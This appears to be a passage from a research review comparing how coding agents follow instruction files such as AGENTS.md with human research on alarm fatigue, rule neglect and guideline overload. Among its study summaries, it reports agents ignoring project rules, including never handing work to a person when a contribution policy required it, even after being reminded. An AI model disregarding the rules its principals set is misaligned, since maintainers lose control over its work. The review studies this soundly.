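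The marker is easy to understand but harder to keep up, because the agent has to remember it for every function. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests coding agents over several turns, supports this distinction. Models followed isolated rules about a file's encoding or location almost perfectly but did much worse on rules that required continuous planning and coordination across the project. Over successive turns, they also kept following rules in the project's files more reliably than rules in the user's messages, which is reassuring for instruction files.

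Agents fail to follow other rules however short the text is. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on the policies that open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it over to a person. They had opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so in most of these failures they hadn't loaded the rule. But they never handed over the work even when the researchers reminded them of the policy or quoted it to them. There were only nine or ten handover runs per agent, but the contrast with disclosure is large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI 77% of the time when the researchers quoted the policy.

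### Rules from real files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied many different rules instead of one. They took instruction files from public repositories and examined the changes that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made while each version of a file was in force. A language model extracted the instructions, and a second model wrote a small program to check each instruction that left visible evidence. That excluded rules like "run the linter before committing", because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran the linter first. Of 14,902 candidate instructions, 2,053 had both a program and at least one change to check.

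On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes to which it applied. That is close to McMillan's figures, but probably by coincidence, because the measurements are so different. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and the other 8.3% only some of the time.

Some of the split arises because many instructions applied to few changes. A quarter applied to only one, so their score had to be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five changes, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. The checking programs are a bigger worry, because only 67 of the 94 that the researchers examined checked what the instruction required. A common mistake was to treat an example from the file as the requirement, so that a program might check for one particular file name instead of a naming style. Such a program would fail every change, however many there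 were, and agents would appear never to follow the instruction. Other programs passed changes that had nothing to do with the instruction, which pushed its score toward 100%.

The study had no comparison group of agents that lacked the instruction, so some of the 59.8% adherence may be what the agents would have done anyway. Adherence was higher for rules about how to write the code (63.6%) than for rules about testing (49.2%), and this difference remained in the stricter analyses. Voria and colleagues don't report whether agents followed individual instructions less often when files contained more of them.

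### Solving the task is a different measure

Most studies of instruction files test whether agents solve more tasks with a file than without one. That comparison is useful to a developer deciding whether to write a file, but it is little evidence of how well agents follow the file's instructions.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. In each task, an agent had to fix a bug or add a feature, and hidden tests determined whether it had succeeded. The agents worked with no instruction file, with one written by a language model, or with the developers' own.

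| Agent and model | Solved, no file | Solved, generated file | Solved, developers' file | Added cost, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 42% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 6% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 15% |

Each success rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. On average across the four agents, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and the generated ones lowered it by about two. Neither change was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on 300 older tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real programming problems.

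The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files made runs 20% more expensive on SWE-bench and 23% more expensive on the new tasks. The developers' files made runs 19% more expensive on average, calculated from the published costs, although the figure for GPT-5.2 has a wide margin of error.

The agents did act on the files. When a file was present, they ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. They ran uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are also the ones that use it, which exaggerates the difference. But on the same tasks, agents also used project-specific tools more with the file than without it.

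Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow the instructions well, but their evidence is compatible with many omissions. They counted how often agents used a tool, but not how often agents failed to use it when they should have. If an agent left McMillan's marker out of 40% of functions, it would still appear to follow the instruction when the number of markers was compared with and without the file.

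The length of the file had no clear relation to success or cost, so the added cost seems to come from what the instructions led agents to do. The best evidence is an experiment in which the researchers deleted sections from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the section on testing, runs cost 21% less on the new tasks and 16% less on SWE-bench, and the success rate didn't change significantly. Apparently the agent had been following testing instructions that made little difference to whether it solved the task.

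GPT-5.1 mini often wasted steps looking for the instruction file and reading it, sometimes repeatedly, although the program had already put it in the model's context. This part of the waste did not come from following the file's instructions.

Generated files also mostly repeated what the agent could read elsewhere. When the researchers removed all other documentation from the projects, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average.

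### Files that save time

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that an agent worked faster and wrote less with an instruction file. Codex, running on GPT-5.2-Codex, recreated 124 real changes to ten projects, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median output fell by 16.58%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. Median total token use hardly changed, because most of the tokens were text the model read.

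They inspected 50 results and confirmed that the agent had made a real attempt at the task, but they didn't test whether the changes were correct. An agent that stopped too early would also finish faster, so the savings could have come with worse work.

It isn't clear why these results differ from those of Gloaguen and colleagues, who also tested Codex with a GPT-5.2 model and developers' own files. Lulla and colleagues used only small changes of at most 100 lines in five files, and chose instruction files that described the project's structure and conventions. They suggest that such a description saves the agent from exploring. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files didn't reduce the number of steps agents took to reach a relevant file.

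Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared two agents on real tasks from three Python projects. The agents worked with no instruction file, with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a set of topic files to open when needed. Each agent did every task three times in each condition, for 288 scored runs in total.

| What the agent received | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6), 15 tasks | Codex (GPT-5.5), 17 tasks |
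|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 53.3% passed | 58.8% passed |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri found no measurable effect on correctness, but the experiment could have missed a large one. On most tasks, agents either passed every time or failed every time, so few tasks could show a difference. By Khatri's simulation, the experiment would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

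Four tasks that agents almost solved suggest why an instruction file might not help. Khatri judged that the agents had failed at the programming itself. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that only retried after a failure. A typical instruction file would not have explained how to design the early renewal.

One file did seem to change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler project, warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per session. With AGENTS.md in the prompt it did so 2.44 times, and with the topic file 1.67 times. Sessions took about 24% less time with either, and correctness didn't change. These figures come from only four or five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the fact, so it may be chance.

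### When following a rule changes nothing

An agent can follow a rule faithfully without solving more tasks. Suppose an agent does what a rule asks with probability a₁ when the rule is in the file, and a₀ when it isn't. Let d be the amount by which doing it raises the chance of solving the task. Then, roughly:

change in success = (a₁ − a₀) · d

McMillan's marker is an extreme case. With the 500-line file, a₁ was 64% and a₀ was zero, so the rule had a large effect on behaviour. But the marker is a comment, which can't make a program work, so d is zero and so is the change in success. After adjusting for the task, McMillan found no link between adherence and the share of tests the agent's code passed, as expected.

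The rule "Run the tests before committing" may have no effect for a different reason. If the agent would run the tests anyway, a₁ and a₀ are equal, no matter how useful testing is.

The same reasoning applies to the agent's total work, with the extra work of following the rule in place of d, plus the work of reading the file. This explains how instruction files can raise costs in one study and save time in another. An instruction to run more tests adds work even if the tests find nothing, while a warning that the full test set takes 20 minutes reduces it. A file with both could raise or lower the total.

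Rules can also make an agent more successful for reasons unrelated to their content. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as rules chosen by experts, even though random rules should rarely contain the right advice for a task. Perhaps any set of rules makes the agent work more carefully.

A project may still need rules that don't change the success rate, such as those on licence notices, naming conventions and disclosure of AI use. These matter to maintainers even if hidden tests never check them. A study that only measures how many tasks agents solve can't show whether the file gets agents to follow such rules.

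### Varying the number of rules

McMillan varied the file's length but did not control how many of its rules applied to the task. The three studies by Gloaguen, Lulla and Khatri and their colleagues mainly varied whether a file was present or how the agent received it. Harada and colleagues added applicable rules step by step while keeping the task the same, but they used short writing tasks, and none of these coding experiments did the same.

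Tests inside agent sessions are scarce and small. In ComplexIF, per-rule adherence did not decline between one rule and three, although the selection of tasks may have hidden a decline. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, irrelevant rules did not measurably reduce adherence to relevant ones, and McMillan's extra lines did not measurably reduce adherence to the marker rule. None of these results shows what happens when 30 rules all apply to the same piece of work.

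*Harness-IF* (2026) scores 256 rules individually in coding sessions and puts them in different places, such as system prompts and project files. Researchers could use such scores to track how well an agent follows one rule as they add others.

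## How people respond to too many alarms and warnings

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes alarm fatigue as the desensitisation of clinicians by numerous alarms, many of them false or irrelevant. The paper recounts the death of an American hospital patient, which the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

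There are several ways a person could come to miss a valid alarm. They may have too many signals to deal with at once (overload). Their reaction to a familiar signal may fade as it repeats, even if the signal has always been right (habituation). Or the alarm may have been wrong so often that they no longer believe it (learned distrust). These causes predict different failures:

| Cause | When people should miss a valid alarm | What should help |
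|---|---|---|
| Overload | In a busy moment, among many other signals | Fewer signals at once |
| Habituation | After many similar alarms, true or false | A changed appearance, or a break |
| Learned distrust | When the same source has often been wrong | Fewer false alarms, or a way to check them |

On a hospital ward, a monitor that sounds constantly usually gives the nurse more to deal with, more repetition and more false alarms all at once, so a slow response could be due to any of them. Laboratory experiments are better at separating these causes.

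### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Distrust can be reasonable even when the detector is good. Suppose a monitor sounds for 99% of dangerous readings and for 5% of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real then depends on how rare the danger is:

| Dangerous readings | True alarms per 10,000 readings | False alarms per 10,000 readings | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
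| 1 in 10 | 990 | 450 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. In the last row, 98% of its alarms are false because so many of the readings are harmless. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of real alarms to only 9%.

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 intensive care patients in 77 beds over 31 days. There were about 2.56 million, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. The checked alarms included 3,861 for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm. Only 502 of these were true, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and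 all 12 were life-threatening. That is about one such emergency for every 320 ventricular tachycardia alarms.

Whether to respond depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let p be the share of alarms that are real, L the harm that a response to a real alarm prevents, and c the cost of responding. Responding is worthwhile on average if:

p · L > c

When p is 2%, responding is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 50 times the burden of responding. A possible cardiac arrest easily meets that threshold, but a reminder about paperwork may not. The time spent responding also adds up. A nurse covering two of the beds in Drew's study would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. At two minutes each, answering them all would take more than six hours.

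Many of the alarms came from very few patients. One patient produced 45% of the checked alarms, because the monitor had trouble detecting the weak heart signal in most of the leads. Another patient's heart rate hovered around the default alarm limit. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### Learned distrust

People respond more often to alarms that are more often true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all the alarms or none.

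Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true leads to more mistakes than necessary. If 75% of alarms are true and someone answers a random 75% of them, 62.5% of their decisions will be right (0.75² + 0.25²). Answering every alarm would make 75% of them right. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993), the students' response rates also changed modestly with the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task.

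Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more all-or-nothing behaviour. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm sounded when a container seemed faulty, and they could not check whether an alarm was true. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, most students answered nearly all of them. In the groups where half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms. These groups also got more of their other work done, so ignoring alarms had a benefit.

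In the second experiment, 80 students could check each alarm against the raw data, which took about eight seconds. Distrust almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were right. Checking left less time for their other task, and the groups with less reliable alarms completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Increasing the time per check to 14 seconds changed little, but adding another task affected the result.

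Distrust doesn't always depend this closely on reliability. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching for road hazards ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. Some earlier driving studies also found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

### Habituation

To isolate habituation, an experiment has to vary the warnings' repetition or appearance without changing how often they are right. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, did this by varying appearance. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting the user's photos, and had to pass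 a quiz on those four before they started.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw 7,248 warnings, more than a third of which involved a dangerous permission. Rejection of dangerous apps fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Distrust may explain some of the decline. Most warnings listed only safe permissions, and the researchers had made sure the apps were harmless, so ignoring a warning did students no harm. But this was true of both groups, so it can't explain the gap of 21 percentage points between them. Students also rejected more of the dangerous apps after a day or more without warnings, as one would expect from habituation.

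The brain's response to a repeated warning can start to weaken within minutes. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them security warnings and ordinary software screenshots, six times each. In most of the brain regions where repetition had an effect, activity kept falling over the six viewings. The overall pattern was similar for warnings and screenshots, so a threatening message did little to prevent the decline.

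### Overload in clinics and hospitals

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared overload with habituation in ordinary medical practice. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received 1.27 million reminders (for example, to offer a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

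Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit lowered the acceptance rate by 30%, so a clinician who accepted 20% at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no significant difference.

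Ancker and colleagues interpret this as overload from complex work and uninformative alerts, but some of their results fit that explanation less well. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Clinicians could also have rejected repeated reminders because they distrusted them or because the reminders were irrelevant. They rejected 88% of repeats when they had rejected the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Often the original reason for rejecting the reminder presumably still applied.

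Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders. If habituation were occurring, acceptance should have started high and then dropped, but this happened with only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65. More of these patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season, which could explain the drop. These results are weaker evidence against habituation than they seem, because the study averaged responses by month and could have missed a faster decline. The brain responses that Kirwan and colleagues measured fell within minutes. The new reminders may also never have seemed new, because they had the same format as thousands of old ones. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

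Most of these figures don't show whether clinicians missed the alerts that mattered. But in a smaller study that Ancker and colleagues describe, experts reviewed patients' charts to find cases where a clinician had been wrong to override a drug-interaction warning. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours and timed how long the nurses took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. They then grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms (those that were false or needed no treatment) the same patient had had in the previous two hours.

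| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | General ward: half answered within | General ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

On the general ward, the slowest responses became much slower, though the median response time didn't rise steadily. The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were, so distrust and overload could each explain the delays. The last row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

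A larger study by Bonafide and others filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours and compared more of these factors. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses responded faster when they had only one patient and more slowly as their shift went on. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times rose by 15% an hour, enough to double in five hours. Overload or tiredness could explain both results. But nurses with less than a year's experience also responded faster, and the researchers suggest that long-term exposure to alarms that require no action may matter more than recent exposure.

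Less than 1% of the monitor alarms called for action, according to *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. Nurses still responded to those in under a minute on average, according to the hospital. They had apparently learned to predict which alarms mattered, and this skill may explain part of what looks like alarm fatigue.

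### Do people respond better when there are fewer alarms?

Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital whose pharmacists went from overriding 93% of drug warnings to 86% after it removed irrelevant ones. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists treated every remaining warning exactly as before, because removing warnings that people always override automatically lowers the override rate. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of every 1,000 warnings, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override. They will then override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. Testing whether their response improved would require tracking the same warnings before and after the removal, just as a test of instruction files has to track the same rules.

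Comparisons between places with more and fewer alerts are inconclusive. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review and a later study that both found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But in a trial of public-health messages, each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

Recent reviews mostly report harm, but they don't separate its causes. Of 48 studies of alerts covered by *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* discusses remedies such as ranking alerts by severity or using software that learns which alerts to suppress, but the evidence it cites for them comes from single-site feasibility studies.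 In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff complained of irrelevant and badly timed alerts. One participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them.

### Which causes apply to agents?

An alarm sounds when there may be a problem, whereas a standing instruction stays in the context the whole time. For an agent, the closest equivalents to alarms are automatically inserted reminders, warnings from code-checking tools, and messages from hooks.

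To learn to distrust an alarm, an agent needs a record of past alarms, and it normally starts each session without one. Using a deployed model doesn't usually change its weights, the numbers set during training. If a code checker gives 500 false warnings over a month, the developer may stop reading them, but an agent starting a new session has no record of them. The agent is therefore less likely than the developer to dismiss a real warning, but it may also investigate the same false warning in every session.

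Distrust could still develop if the agent saved a memory that the checker is usually wrong, or if its training included many warnings that didn't matter. Within a session, earlier false warnings also stay in the context window, where they can influence how the model responds to later warnings. No published experiment seems to have tested an agent with a series of false alarms followed by a real one, so it is unknown whether any of this happens in practice.

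Habituation has no direct equivalent either, because repetition doesn't change a model with fixed weights. Repeated text might still do harm, because it makes the context longer and can interfere with similar text. But in two recent experiments, repeated reminders mostly helped.

In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), agents had to avoid reading certain records because reading them was harmful. For three of the five models, a sentence spelling out what this rule implied prevented a third to a half of the harmful reads when it appeared once, and most of them when it was attached as a note to every record. The sentence didn't help GPT-4o mini, which did worse with the notes. Repeating the sentence also put it right next to each decision, so its position may have mattered more than the repetition.

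*Omni-Life* (2026) tests assistants that follow live audio and video and have to speak up at the right moments. Periodic reminders of the task substantially increased how often four of the models did so. With a reminder every five seconds, Google's Gemini caught 20.5% of these moments instead of 3.4%, but its unwanted responses rose from 0.57 to 5.16 a minute. This is almost the reverse of alarm fatigue, since the model responded too often instead of too rarely. Each reminder was also a new message, which can prompt a reply regardless of its content. These results don't show whether later reminders work as well as the first.

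Overload is the cause that applies best to models, because it can occur within a single context. Models followed each rule less often when they had more rules to satisfy in the same answer. A second task often had the same effect. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* recommends that training reward models for following instructions under such a load, so newer models may do better.

The similarity has limits. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, but irrelevant rules did agents no measurable harm in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. In McMillan's coding sessions, the agent followed its rule less as the session went on, much as nurses slowed down during a shift. But the agent can't have been tired, and it had no repeated alarm to get used to, because the file stated the rule only once. In the tests by Canaverde and colleagues, models still followed a new rule well when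 it came late in a long conversation.

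## How people follow large bodies of rules and procedures

Standing instructions work more like written procedures than like alarms, so research on how people follow rulebooks may be the closer comparison. An alarm prompts people to respond when it sounds, but a procedure is easier to miss because they have to remember it or look it up and then judge whether it applies.

Much of that research shows that rulebooks are long, outdated or unpopular, which doesn't establish that people follow each rule less often when there are more rules. As with agents, a proper test has to measure how often the same rule is followed as others are added. Psychologists have come close to this in the laboratory.

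### Knowing a rule but not following it

People sometimes describe a rule correctly but act as if it didn't exist, which psychologists call goal neglect. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) measured this in 88 adults in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*. Each person did two computer tasks, each with five rules. The rules determined which key to press for different displays, such as two animal photographs with symbols between them, and people had about two seconds to respond. Before the tasks began, the researchers asked people how they would respond to each kind of display, and corrected them until they got every answer right.

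They then responded correctly only 56% of the time on average. Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if someone got fewer than a quarter of its displays right, which happened in 28% of cases. In 65% of those cases, or about 18% of all cases, the person could still state the rule correctly after the task. Language models also broke rules that they could restate in the experiments on long conversations.

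Everyone in this study had the same number of rules. But Duncan and colleagues report from earlier experiments that people neglect a given rule more often when the instructions contain more rules. This happens even when people know they won't need the other rules in the next part of the session.

Roberts and Anderson (2014), in *Task structure complexity and goal neglect in typically developing children*, tested the effect of a single unneeded rule. They taught a matching game to 66 children, half of them with three rules and half with four. After some practice, they told the second group to ignore the fourth rule, and both groups played the same three-rule game. The children who had learned the extra rule neglected the others more. This comparison is close to ideal for this report's question because both groups had the same task and the same remaining rules. However, the second group had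 to suppress a rule they had practised, which may be harder than never having needed it.

Adults also missed more targets when they had to learn four rules rather than two in a brain-imaging experiment reported in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*. This happened even though a cue showed them which rule to use at any moment, so they never had to apply more than one at a time.

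However, neglect may not depend on the total number of rules. Bhandari and Duncan found that when a task divides into separate parts, neglect depends on the complexity of each part, not of the whole task. The children's fourth rule belonged to the same matching game as the other three, so it could still interfere. The experiments on models likewise suggest that rules interfere with each other most when they apply to the same part of a task.

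Unneeded rules seem to affect agents less than they affected the children, and they did agents no measurable harm in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. One likely reason is that an agent has the full text in its context, while the children had to rely on memory.

The failures also differ in timing. Bhandari and Duncan found that neglect develops and then stabilises in the first few trials, as people first put the instructions into practice. McMillan's coding agent lapsed more intermittently, often including its marker again after leaving it out.

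### Remembering more advice, but a smaller share of it

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get enough correction to learn every rule by heart. A patient may get ten pieces of advice from a doctor and remember four. In *Recalling and Intending to Enact Health Recommendations*, McDonald, McDonald and colleagues (2017) ran two online experiments on how the number of recommendations affects recall. They randomly assigned people to read different numbers of recommendations, such as "Quit smoking", each with a short explanation, and then asked them to recall as many as they could.

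The first experiment had 193 participants and lists of 2 to 20 recommendations. The second had 266 participants and lists of 2 to 12, and participants also reported which recommendations they planned to follow. The table gives the average effect of adding one recommendation.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number recalled | +0.33 | +0.29 |
| Share recalled | −1.6 percentage points | −4.9 points |
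| Number people planned to follow | Not measured | +0.06 |
| Share people planned to follow | Not measured | −3.0 points |

People given 12 recommendations instead of two in the second experiment would therefore recall about three more and plan to follow about 0.6 more, while the share they planned to follow would fall by about 30 percentage points. Some of that fall may come from how the researchers measured plans, because people answered in their own words and someone who intended to follow all 12 recommendations might not have listed them all. Planning to exercise is also easier than doing it, and the researchers didn't check whether people carried out their plans.

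These results show why the number of rules followed is a different measure from per-rule adherence. If someone follows each of n rules with probability p, they follow n · p rules on average. That product can rise while p falls. Vasileva's formula for language models gives an example:

| Rules given | Per-rule adherence | Rules followed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 56% | 2.3 |
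| 8 | 41% | 3.3 |
| 12 | 29% | 3.5 |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that the best length for a list of recommendations depends on its aim. A long list makes sense if following any of the recommendations would do some good, because people will follow more of them in total. A short list is better if people need to follow the whole set, such as taking one drug and a second that controls its side effects. Many project rules also need to be followed as a set, because an agent can't make up for leaving out a licence notice by adopting a new naming convention.

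McDonald and colleagues suggest that people who receive a lot of advice store it under a general theme. A theme such as "healthy lifestyle" may later remind them to eat vegetables and exercise but not to wash their hands. An agent doesn't need to rely on a theme while the rules are in its context window, but compaction causes a similar loss because summaries tend to keep what fits the main task and drop much of the rest.

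### Does more advice change behaviour less?

Health programmes provide evidence on what people do when given different amounts of advice. *When it Comes to Lifestyle Recommendations, More is Sometimes Less* (Wilson, Senay and colleagues, 2015) combined 150 research reports on programmes about diet, exercise and smoking. It measured improvement in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in a group differ from each other. An improvement of 0.33 means the average participant ends up doing better than about 63% of the group did at the start.

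| Recommendations | All programmes | Programmes for patients | Programmes for other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | | |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 2–3 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 4 or more | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Programmes with two or three recommendations worked best overall. Wilson and colleagues argue that a single recommendation doesn't motivate people enough, while four or more demand too much. The difference between one recommendation and two or three was small for patients, who presumably already had a stronger reason to change. It was large when volunteers from the community ran the programme (0.01 for one, 0.37 for two or three) and almost absent when other people did (0.36 and 0.34).

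If people's capacity were the only limit, one recommendation should have produced the most change in each behaviour. It didn't, so overload alone can't explain the results. Because boredom and motivation have no obvious counterpart in a model, there is no reason to expect an agent to follow three rules better than one.

A later meta-analysis involving some of the same researchers found no peak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Promotion Interventions Targeting Multiple Behaviors*, combined 364 reports covering 186,729 participants, and added programmes on HIV, alcohol and drugs. Improvement increased by about 0.03 standard deviations with each additional recommendation, with no significant sign of levelling off. Four recommendations produced an estimated 0.10 standard deviations more improvement than none.

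Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the studies analysed their data differently. Wilson and colleagues sorted programmes into four groups, while the later study fitted a trend across the exact number of recommendations. The later study is larger, but about 87% of its samples had four recommendations or fewer. It is therefore good evidence that moving from one recommendation to three doesn't usually backfire, but weak evidence about what happens with ten recommendations.

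Neither meta-analysis can settle whether people follow each recommendation less when they are given more of them. The researchers compared different programmes, and those with more recommendations may also differ in other ways, although both analyses adjusted for some of these differences, including programme length. Both also measured average improvement in behaviour and health, not how often people followed each recommendation.

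Changing one habit can also help with another. Zhang and colleagues found that people who improved their alcohol use, drug use or HIV-related behaviour also tended to improve in other areas, but found no such link for exercise, diet or smoking. Anand and Chattaraj found that rules for models can support each other too.

The observational study *Healthcare-delivered lifestyle recommendations and their association with health behaviors in Iran* is consistent with the later meta-analysis. People who had received all six nutrition recommendations had 32% higher odds of a better diet score than those who had received two or fewer. But people who take more interest in their health may both receive more advice and eat better.

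### More guidance than time

People have limited time as well as limited memory. Yarnall, Østbye and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Family Physicians as Team Leaders* that an American family doctor with 2,500 patients would need 21.7 hours a day to follow national guidelines on prevention and chronic disease and treat the patients' acute problems.

A simple calculation shows how a shortage of time lowers adherence. Suppose n tasks take t hours each and a person has T hours. Once the work no longer fits, the share of tasks they can complete is at most:

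maximum share completed = T / (n · t)

A doctor with 21.7 hours of work and an eight-hour day could complete at most 37% of the work. If new guidelines added 10% to the workload, the maximum would fall to about 34%, even if the doctor remembered and agreed with every guideline. Tasks differ in length, so a doctor could complete a larger share of them by doing the quick ones first. The estimate covers only the work the guidelines require and doesn't show which tasks doctors actually leave out.

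*Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care* cites an estimate that prevention alone would take seven hours a day, while clinicians spend 27% of their day on direct clinical care. It also reports that only 8% of American adults receive all the preventive services that guidelines recommend for them. Because this figure counts only adults who receive every recommended service, it looks worse than the rate for each service. If an adult needed ten services and had a 78% chance of receiving each, independently of the others, the chance of receiving all ten would be about 8%. The low figure therefore doesn't show that each new guideline makes doctors neglect the others.

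Public agencies face the same problem when legislators pass new policies without providing more staff. Zink, Knill and Steinebach call the result policy triage, in which an agency decides which tasks to carry out and which to neglect. Their 2024 paper, *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, compares agencies facing this choice in five European countries.

In *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024) test their theory that overburdened authorities move resources from old policies to new ones. Their test case is the introduction of the US Acid Rain Program, which limited pollution from power plants. A case like this comes closer to an experiment on the number of rules than a comparison of large and small agencies does, because researchers can track the older policies before and after a new one arrives.

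A growing number of policies doesn't lead to the same neglect everywhere, so the number has to be judged against the capacity to carry them out. In the *Conclusion* to *Triage Bureaucracy*, Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) report that some countries and agencies have kept triage under control, while others neglect tasks often and severely. Their chapter on *The United Kingdom* describes a sharp divide between environmental and social policy in England, with the Environment Agency as an example of frequent and severe triage.

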